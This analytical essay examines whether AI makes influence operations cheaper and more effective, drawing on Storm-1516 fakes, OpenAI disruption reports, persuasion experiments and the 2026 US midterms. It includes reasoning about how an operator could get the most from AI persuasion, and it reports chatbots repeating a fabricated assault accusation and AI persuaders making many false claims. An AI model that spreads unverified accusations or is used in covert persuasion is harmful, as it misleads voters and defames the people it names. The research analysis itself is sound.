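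Large numbers of variants are a problem because raters are scarce. R Street counted 304 ratings for each successful correction when AI wrote the note and 908 when a person did. At those rates, correcting 2,000 variants would take about 600,000 ratings with AI notes, or 1.8 million with human ones. An operator can produce the variants in an afternoon. Haugen's argument is strongest here, because the defence handles each post separately and depends on volunteers' time. Few of those variants would reach an audience, though, and correcting only those would take far less work.

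### The notes on Storm-1516's stories

The most widely quoted test of Community Notes against an influence operation comes from Bloomberg's investigation of Storm-1516. Notes flagged fewer than 20% of nearly 200 fakes, according to an online summary of a Bloomberg podcast with Sarah Holder and Stephanie Baker, *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026). The 20% figure is second-hand, and Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's written investigation, *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), does not include it, though it gives a matching total of more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023.

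It is also unclear whether the figure counts fakes or posts. The podcast summary uses both words, and a single story can appear in dozens of posts. If Bloomberg checked one prominent post for each story, fewer than 40 of those posts had a note, and other copies may have received notes more or less often. The stories span more than two and a half years, so the figure doesn't describe X in October 2026, after AI had begun writing notes in large numbers. The figure is plausible because it is close to the 26% of misleading election posts that displayed a note in 2024.

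Rewording probably had little to do with these failures. Storm-1516 mostly invents new stories, which no list of known messages would contain, and it depends on a few accounts with large followings. Meduza reports that the X account Johnny Midnight published almost 60 of the fakes to more than 630,000 followers. The account had paid for a blue check mark, which makes its posts more visible. X could have found the account without comparing wording or tracing devices. After Bloomberg asked about it, X banned the account, then reinstated it a week later without comment.

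## Whether cheaper content reaches and moves people

A post that survives moderation can affect an election in several ways, or not at all. For example, a post might falsely claim that a senator secretly owns a yacht. Half a million people might scroll past it (reach). A few readers might believe it and think worse of the senator (persuasion). Thousands of others might not believe it but still argue about it for a week, so that the senator has to answer questions about the yacht instead of talking about hospitals (agenda-setting, or influence over what people talk about). The debate over Haugen's warning often fails to distinguish these effects, but researchers measure them in different ways, and an operation can succeed at one while failing at the others.

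### Two campaigns that few people saw

OpenAI can see what operators make with ChatGPT, and it usually tries to find out what happened to the material. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group was behind the posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Linvill could find no engagement with those posts on X.

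The other group produced comments and images attacking US tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology. Its operators told ChatGPT to include only President Trump, not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected this group to a network of probably fake accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The finding is fairly credible, because OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, which gave it a reason to make the threat sound serious. Even if the posts had spread, their effect would have been hard to isolate, because many Americans were already worried about electricity prices.

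OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate Russian campaign. It promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

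The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising these articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also generated replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), and another designed logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

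Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had more, with around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If all 12 were that size, they would have had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, but one person can follow several channels and some followers may be fake.

OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale published by Brookings that grades how far material spreads. Category One is for posts that stay on one platform and attract nobody outside the operation. Category Three is for material that appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real communities, and Category Six is for operations that provoke a government response or a call to violence. A story in one small newspaper can therefore score higher than a post that a million people scroll past, and the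 scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

OpenAI also sees only part of any operation. The institute's articles and country reports did not come from OpenAI's models, so if the operators had written their own advertisements, OpenAI might never have noticed the institute. It can't see how many people visited the website or how X ranked the posts. It also can't see operators who use open-weight models, and they may be more careful and more successful. The Iranian and Russian campaigns it rated 4 and 5 in October show that some operators spread their stories much further.

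### When a few posts get most of the views

Storm-1516 is the main counter-example on reach. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) found that 30 of its false claims about France and Germany had reached "hundreds of millions of viewers". France and Germany together have about 150 million inhabitants, so the figure must include people elsewhere or count the same people more than once. Platforms also tend to count a view whenever a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it. Even if the true figure is much lower, the audience was far larger than the Burke Institute's.

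In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, the political scientist Ben Tappin argues that successful online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. An operator gains less from using AI to make a post 50% more persuasive than from having one influencer show the original post to twice as many people.

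Tappin's argument supports Haugen's critics, because making content cheaper to write does not attract an audience. But an operator who can afford many attempts may need only one that reaches many people.

### Experiments on reading and conversation

Experiments can show whether content persuades people once they pay attention to it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and his colleagues had Americans read articles by either foreign propagandists or GPT-3, then asked whether they agreed with the propagandists' main points. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and they could be as persuasive as the propagandists' when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions, picked the best results or did both. The results of the later experiment with DC Weekly's articles were consistent with this.

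*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from three experiments with 4,829 people. AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Language models can therefore almost certainly write text that persuades people who read it.

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of conversational AI. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Across the conditions tested, the AI moved opinion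 by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

The *Nature* study measured support for candidates, which is closer to a vote. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with an AI that argued for one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved support by about two to three points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who opposed the AI's candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*,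 2025).

These points measure how far people's support moved on a 100-point scale, not how many people changed their vote. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, so a small average movement can matter in a close race but may make no difference in a safe one.

Most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, so six minutes of argument could do little to change them. But in the *Nature* study, AI moved opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points. An operator would therefore probably have more success with an obscure ballot measure or a little-known candidate than with a presidential race, which supports the exception that sceptics allow for small local contests.

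### Why the AI was persuasive

In the *Science* experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, though many people worry that AI will study each voter and tailor its message. Hackenburg and colleagues gained much more by telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which made it 27% more persuasive than when it was simply told to be persuasive. Models that made more checkable claims tended to change people's opinions more.

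In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But lying in itself didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that make a lot of claims seem to make more errors as well, and the errors don't seem to make readers less persuaded.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that voters may struggle to spot disinformation for themselves.

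The 2026 paper compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

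When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since had extra coaching, though participants found it more human-like. An influence operation's persona is likely to look like a machine if it answers a stranger instantly with 294 words full of statistics, but if it writes like a person, it loses the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders. Even then, the AI would still be useful to an operator, who could get the equivalent of a champion debater in thousands of conversations for a few cents each.

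The operator wouldn't need a leading company's model for this either. In the 2025 study, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, draft at least 12 answers at each turn. Another model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the answer most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a much larger OpenAI model's. The selecting model was an adapted version of GPT-4o, so copying the method exactly would still depend on OpenAI, but an operator could presumably train an open-weight model to pick the answers.

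### How quickly the effects fade

After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained in the *Science* study, and about a third of the effect remained in the *Nature* study.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

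An operator who wants to change votes would therefore do better to start close to the election or talk to the same voters repeatedly. Starting late would also give platforms and journalists less time to respond. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, because these studies mostly tested one conversation on each issue.

### From a paid survey to a feed

Participants in these experiments are paid to read or chat, while people scrolling through social media can ignore a post, stop halfway through or see a reply that contradicts it. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas an influence operation hides its purpose. Hiding it may not help much, since in one of the experiments described below, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

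In the *Science* study, some participants read a single 200-word message by an AI instead of having a conversation, which is a little closer to seeing a post in a feed. The conversations were more persuasive than the messages, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points. Most of the effect of a conversation therefore came from reading an argument at all, and the survey made sure that participants read one. The advantage of conversation may also depend on the model or the subject. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages and messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

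*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. In its two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. A chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. About five points remained after five weeks.

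The researchers then tested how many people would choose to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and got 55 conversations. Of the 8,253 users who saw an advertisement offering a dollar to take part, 73, or less than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, advertising to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 minds.

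Chen and his colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot, because they assumed that the video would have only 1% of its survey effect in real life but didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. The 1% was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain in real life for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%.

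The median discount would reduce video's five-point effect to 0.7 points. At the researchers' price of five cents a view, video would then cost about $7 per person persuaded. The same discount would raise the chatbot's cost from $74 to about $530. The right discount for the chatbot is probably smaller, because people who click on an advertisement and start typing have chosen to pay attention. "Persuaded" here means giving a different answer about a policy, which is easier to achieve than a different vote.

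An operator's results depend far more on how many people see its posts than on how many variants it produces. In the earlier example, an operator posted 2,000 variants of a message and got 300 views. If each view came from a different person and the posts worked as well as the tuition video did in the survey, about 39 people would change their answers. With the experts' median discount, that falls to five or six people, and to about two after five weeks. Even this is optimistic, since people can skip a post. But if ten million people saw one of the posts, 5,000 would still have changed their answers after five weeks, even by the lowest expert estimate.

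Chatbots have improved since Chen and his colleagues tested them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. That affects the second step, acceptance, but people still have to start the conversation. An influence operation might draw them in without advertising by having its personas reply to people who are already discussing politics. The bot network that Linvill's team exposed in 2024 replied to people in this way, and the account that held conversations in a real Iranian activist's name had contacts who already trusted him. Neither case shows how many people changed their minds.

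### Russian accounts and voters in 2016

Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarer. In the best-known study of the 2016 Russian operation, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed the same Americans more than once during the campaign and linked their answers to their Twitter feeds. This let them check whether people whose feeds contained more posts from Russian accounts changed their views differently from people whose feeds contained fewer.

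1% of the users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, most of whom already opposed Hillary Clinton, saw the most. Posts from American politicians and news organisations heavily outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and his colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is probably the critics' best evidence, since it concerns a real operation and real voters. But it covers only Twitter, and the Internet Research Agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram. A survey of this kind can also miss a small effect that would matter in a very close state. And it can't test Haugen's claim that operators now produce better work than was possible in 2016.

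Better quality wouldn't by itself get posts in front of undecided voters, though, or reduce the amount of competing material from American politicians. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues take this view in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect most people to keep reading little political news and think lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They also expect AI to help groups with few resources produce material, which is close to Haugen's point about cost.

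### How invented purchases changed the conversation about Zelenskyy

*Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the Clemson researchers who study Storm-1516, examines how much of a public conversation an operation can take over. The researchers think beliefs and votes may be the wrong things to measure, or at least not the only ones.

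Narrative laundering means hiding where a story came from. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill described how Storm-1516 does it. The operators invent a story and post it online. They then use social media influencers, as a marketing company would, to introduce it to communities likely to want to believe it. If this works, real people start repeating the story without knowing it came from Russia.

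The researchers chose 11 stories, spread over about a year and a half, in which Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly spent a fortune. In one, he bought a villa in Egypt. In another, he was the first buyer of a Bugatti Tourbillon sports car, and in a third, his wife bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery in New York.

The stories were useful because of their vocabulary. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before the operation did, and it is hard to discuss the story without using the word. The researchers could therefore measure each story's success without reading millions of posts. They counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy, and then counted how many of those also contained the story's keyword:

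share of the conversation = posts with "Zelenskyy" and the keyword / all posts with "Zelenskyy"

The researchers calculated this for several weeks before each story appeared, when it was close to zero, and again afterwards. Counts were also easier to get than the posts themselves, because X has restricted researchers' access to its data. But they read a large sample of posts in full to check that the keywords matched the right ones.

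In the week after a story about an invented purchase appeared, posts about it made up an average of about 8% of all X posts about Zelenskyy. Linvill said that any marketing company would be proud of such a share. The sudden rise from almost nothing is strong evidence that the stories caused these posts, because there was no real purchase to discuss.

The researchers also tracked Google searches for the stories. These are a valuable second measure because fake accounts can inflate the number of posts on X, but an operator has much less reason to fake searches. A search doesn't show belief, since somebody who looks up "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking whether the story is false.

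The same is true of the posts. Someone who mocks the Cartier story, or a fact-checker who corrects it, adds as much to its share as someone who believes it. That suits the researchers' purpose, since they wanted to know what people were talking about, but it means the 8% doesn't measure success in deceiving people.

It is also unclear how much other discussion the stories displaced. If people wrote their usual 920,000 posts about Zelenskyy and another 80,000 about his jewellery, the story would make up 8% of the posts without reducing discussion of the war. If they usually wrote a million posts and the total stayed the same, the story would have replaced 80,000 posts about something else. Only in the second case would the operation have distracted people from other news about him.

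These 11 stories were also only a small part of Storm-1516's output, and they were well documented, perhaps partly because they spread well. The average for all of its stories could be much lower. A national election campaign also generates far more posts than a conversation about one foreign leader on one platform, so the same number of Storm-1516 posts would be a much smaller share of the total.

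### How propaganda could work without persuading

Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing somebody's mind. His example is a policymaker who sees thousands of posts about Zelenskyy's luxury cars and concludes that this is what voters care about. The policymaker might then become more cautious about sending aid to Ukraine, even if neither they nor most of the people posting believe the story. The target of such a story may also have to spend time denying it, and journalists who report the denial tell new readers about the accusation.

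This is a plausible explanation of what Russia hopes to gain, and it answers critics who treat unchanged votes as proof of failure. But the count of posts supports only the first part of the explanation. To show that the strategy worked, researchers would also need evidence that policymakers noticed the conversation, misjudged public opinion because of it and acted differently. Without that evidence, the claim could become impossible to disprove, since an operator can get almost any story discussed somewhere.

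The Zelenskyy stories support Haugen's general warning better than the persuasion experiments do, because they show that a real operation measurably changed what large numbers of people discussed. They support her claim about cost less well, since a person could invent the Cartier story in a few minutes, and it spread because a network of influencers had followers who wanted to hear it.

The sceptics' point about finite attention applies here too. If each post was about only one story, 13 stories could not each take 8% of the conversation in the same week, because together they would account for 104% of the posts.

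## What happened in the 2026 midterms

In mid-October 2026, people familiar with US intelligence told Bloomberg that Russia, China and Iran were all trying to influence the midterms. According to Bloomberg's report, Russian operators were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. Operators backed by China had picked out races that mattered for US policy towards China, and Iranian operators wanted to weaken faith in the electoral system. The sources knew of no foreign attempt to break into voting systems or change the count.

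### What officials said before the vote

On 21 October, two Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, described to journalists a classified report they had read on foreign meddling. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), they said Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the online scene "a carnival" but had seen no sign that any foreign country could interfere with voting itself, or intended to.

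Warner and Himes had a partisan reason to stress Russian activity, because the fakes then in the news attacked Democrats. But researchers at Clemson, Graphika and Alethea, a company that analyses online threats, linked some of those fakes to Russia by studying how they spread on X.

Officials became more definite about foreign use of AI as the vote approached. In mid-October, Bloomberg's sources could not say whether foreign operators were using AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, as they had done elsewhere. A week later, Meduza wrote that the classified report described Moscow using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in individual candidates.

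Some of the warnings were based on what Russia had done in other countries. Linvill told NPR that Russian operators had used the same methods in half a dozen countries within six months, most recently across Europe. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue was more worried about AI agents that could run a whole campaign, from research to distribution. Such agents would cut most of the costs that cheaper writing doesn't reduce, but Schafer did not point to a midterm operation that used them this way.

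### Federal cutbacks in election security

By then, the Trump administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Jessica Brandt once directed, arguing that both units curtailed free speech. Schafer told Drozdiak that the United States had scaled back its work against influence operations as the capabilities to run them grew.

The cuts also affected people outside Washington. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 14 October 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening. Each partner sees a different part of an operation. An intelligence agency may learn who gave the orders, a platform can see which accounts share a device, and a county election office may be the first to hear that voters believe a false story about its ballots. If they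 stop sharing information, each may have evidence that means little by itself.

In October 2024, Storm-1516 posted a fake video of someone tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. A day later, the FBI and two other federal agencies said publicly that Russians had made it, which gave local officials an authoritative statement to show voters. In 2026, the public instead heard about the classified report from two opposition politicians, whom many Republicans had little reason to trust.

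The free-speech objection has some merit, because a platform may feel pressure to remove lawful posts when the government calls about them. The objection applies much less to a public statement that a video is fake and came from abroad.

A White House spokeswoman told Bloomberg by email that the administration was prosecuting election crimes, making election infrastructure more secure and protecting vulnerable voters from fraud and coercion. Those measures could protect the vote count, but they would not help anyone identify a foreign persona on X. Trump has repeatedly rejected the intelligence agencies' findings that Russia tried to help his 2016 campaign, though he accused China of interfering in the 2020 election in a televised address in the summer of 2026.

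Research presented at a meeting in Washington days before the vote found that local election offices also needed more money and expertise to deal with AI, and better coordination with AI companies and civil society, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026).

### The celebrity deepfakes

In early September, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned about AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. It attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian network of automated accounts that posted the clips on X under the logos of real news outlets. Some clips claimed that celebrities were taking money to support Democrats, and some carried the hashtag "#AllDemocratsAreCriminals", according to Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*.

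Gordon also quotes an analyst, Yuliia Dukach, who links celebrity deepfakes to Storm-1516. Bloomberg and Bot Blocker both attributed the celebrity videos to Matryoshka. Both attributions point to Russia, but Storm-1516 relies on influencers with real followers, while the celebrity videos seem to have had few real viewers.

Meduza reports that Bloomberg found posts from the Russian bots showing tens or hundreds of thousands of views. Some reached 200,000 views in the first hour and then gained no more, with almost no likes or reposts. When real people share a video, its view count usually keeps rising as it spreads from group to group, and some viewers respond. A count that jumps and then freezes suggests that software produced the views. Fake views make a story look popular to anyone who comes across it, and perhaps also to whoever is paying for the operation.

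AI almost certainly made these videos cheaper and better than they could have been in 2016, and they are probably the best example from the midterms of the previously impossible quality Haugen describes. But Bloomberg's evidence suggests that the operators still failed to attract an audience.

The evidence on variants is less clear. Using three celebrities to deliver one message produces variants, and a fingerprint of the De Niro clip would not match the Cher clip. But Meduza's account does not describe X blocking some versions and missing others, so the case doesn't test Haugen's explanation. It does show that the operation persisted, since the first warning came about six weeks before Bloomberg published its investigation.

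### The video about James Talarico

On Tuesday 20 October, an account with few followers posted two fake videos on X that baselessly accused Talarico of sexual assault. The account was a month old. Its profile gave a location in the United States, but X had publicly marked it as possibly using a proxy.

According to NPR, fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. One of the three had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had taken their posts down.

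A Meduza article published on Friday gives a higher figure, more than 1.3 million views for one post. Both figures count views, not voters. About one American in 11 lives in Texas, so if the 857,000 views had come from different Americans spread evenly across the country, about 78,000 would have come from Texans, including people too young to vote. The true number could be higher, because Texans had more reason to be interested, or lower, because the count includes repeat views, foreigners and possibly bots.

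Researchers quickly attributed the video to Storm-1516 because they recognised its methods. The three large accounts had spread the operation's stories before. Linvill said its videos typically show real actors whose faces the operators have swapped using AI, and Graphika also judged that AI had probably produced these two videos. In 2024, Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

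Low cost explains little about this case. If the operators followed their usual method, they still had to find and film an actor, and they may have paid at least one influencer. They had attacked Walz in much the same way two years earlier with older tools. The operation also contradicts Gordon's broader claim that Russia no longer needs real people to spread disinformation because AI chatbots now run most of its bots. The bots acted first, but the story got its audience from the three large accounts.

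The operators also needed few variants. They made two videos, and the large accounts reposted one of them, so X could have matched the copies with a fingerprint. The operators succeeded mainly because X was slow. For about 12 hours, the video had come from a month-old account with a suspected proxy, and 15 apparent bots had shared it at once. Behaviour-based detection uses this kind of evidence. If X had acted then and blocked copies of the file, the influencers might have had nothing to post.

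We can't tell from the result of the Senate race whether the video changed any votes, because too much else affected it. Linvill thinks such stories mainly reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, told NPR that Russian posts in the last weeks were meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect who turned out, which an opinion poll about the candidates could easily miss.

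The Talarico video was not the only such attack. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) counted three Democratic Senate candidates the operation had invented claims about. NPR mentions fake news reports of corruption and messages about Democrats abandoning Israel. Three candidates is a small number for an operation that could supposedly produce a fake about every candidate in the country, which suggests that Storm-1516 was choosing close or important races.

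### How AI tools repeated the accusation

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, repeated the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, Brandt writes in her Council on Foreign Relations article. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither replied to NewsGuard's request for comment.

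Brandt thinks this happened because the tools encountered a data void. In the hours after a story breaks, posts may repeat it before any reliable article refutes it. She thinks a chatbot should tell users when it has found little on a subject, as many search engines do.

NewsGuard tested how the tools answered but did not measure how many voters asked the question. Someone who asked it had probably heard the rumour already, so the tools may have confirmed the story more often than they introduced it. Confirmation could still matter to someone who was unsure. Asking a chatbot about the video itself might not have helped because, according to Ahmed, most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated video, even when they had made it themselves.

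The potential audience was large. Xinhua cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information, but people may absorb a summary at the top of a search page without deciding to trust it.

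Russia has long tried to borrow other people's credibility. Brandt says it used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites in 2016, hired unsuspecting freelance journalists in 2020 and channelled money to right-leaning influencers in 2024. The chatbots lent Storm-1516 similar credibility without payment. She doubts that the group planned this, but other Russian operators do target chatbots. According to Drozdiak, the research company CASM Technology found that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

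Cheap text may be most useful to an operator when it is aimed at search systems. A person won't read 2,000 versions of an article, but a search system can index them all, and on an obscure subject they might outnumber the reliable pages. The Talarico accusation reached the chatbots with far less text than that.

### AI-made advertising by campaigns

American campaigns used AI far more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-made advertisements, many of them obviously not real footage. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes examples from California that show Steve Hilton, who lost the race for governor, as a gladiator in a crowded coliseum and Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman.

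Other ads were realistic. One showed New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and warning him not to say "affordable". Hochul never said it, the walk never took place, and the ad had no AI disclaimer, according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*. In a survey reported by Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

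Unlike a covert operation, an ad like the one about Hochul has a sponsor whom voters can punish. Campaigns evidently worried less about a backlash than they used to. PolitiFact, reporting on AI ads in the Texas Senate race, cited a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of one. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had since made the practice seem normal.

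The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies these ads through AI disclaimers, reports by news media and by AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, and suspicious images that staff flag for the team to confirm. It covers broadcast television, streaming television and online ads. To estimate spending, it adds up AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent to show each ad.

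| Count published | AI-made ads found | Spending on showing them | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | $606,000 |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | $488,000 |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million | $623,000 |

The method misses ads whose AI content is hard to spot and undisclosed. Only 30 states require any disclaimer, Greenwood reports, and just 27% of the 220 ads had one. The method also over-represents ads that caused controversy, because journalists write about those. But the total includes all spending on any ad made even partly with AI, so if a sponsor spends $2 million showing an ad with three seconds of AI footage, the full $2 million counts.

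Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 ads and Democrats for 12%. The gap could partly reflect which ads are easiest to spot, but a survey of political consultants also found that more Republicans than Democrats used AI every day. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the journalism institute Poynter put the Republican share at 90%. That figure is more likely to be a share of spending, or to come from a different count, than to be a share of ads in an updated Wesleyan list. To reach 90%, the list would have needed almost 200 more ads within a month, all of them Republican.

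These sums don't show what the ads cost to make, because a television station charges the same for 30 seconds whether the ad cost $500 or $50,000 to make. AI ads are cheaper to produce, according to *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026). But if AI cut the production cost of an average ad on the October list from $30,000 to $1,000, the sponsor would still pay $623,000 to show it, and the total bill would fall by only about 4%. The rise from under $50,000 in 2024 to $187 million therefore measures how widely campaigns adopted AI, and doesn't support Haugen's claim about price. If anything, it supports her critics, who say that reaching people is the expensive part.

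The spending also helps show the relative scale of the foreign operations. At five cents a view, the price Chen and his colleagues used for video advertising, $137 million would buy about 2.7 billion views, more than 3,000 times as many as the Talarico video got in its first day. Even if television costs ten times as much per view, voters saw AI-made material from American campaigns far more often than they saw that video.

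### Judgements during and after the vote

Casey Newton's Platformer column "The AI election that wasn't" is poor evidence that deepfakes or covert operations had failed. He published it on 27 October, a week before the vote, and its subheading, "Voters have other things on their minds — for now", suggests that he was writing at least partly about whether voters cared about AI as an issue.

On election day, Newton reported that the leading AI companies had set up war rooms, teams that watch for trouble while people vote. Facebook made the idea familiar in 2018. A team at an AI company can close an operator's account or correct a chatbot that is repeating a false story, which would have been useful on the morning of 21 October.

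Bode and Groome published their lessons on 19 November but drew them from the researchers' meeting held before the vote. They wrote that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective AI is in elections.

Linvill said in an interview that Jackson and Hendrix published on 6 December that Storm-1516 had put out new stories "just last week". An operation aimed only at winning the midterms would have had little reason to continue after the vote. This fits his October comment to NPR that Russia's main concern is always Ukraine. It also means that seats won and lost are a bad measure of the operation's success.

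Himes, Warner and Bloomberg's sources all gave their reassurances about voting systems before 3 November, so those do not cover election day. Researchers had told NPR to expect fakes about voting and ballot processing in the final days. Full accounts also take time. The intelligence agencies published their findings on the 2016 election two months after the vote, and Facebook disclosed the Russian advertisements ten months after it.

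### What a lack of evidence can show

How much silence tells us depends on how likely investigators were to notice something. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a further large operation took place, and *d* the chance that investigators would have found it. If they find nothing, the chance that it took place falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

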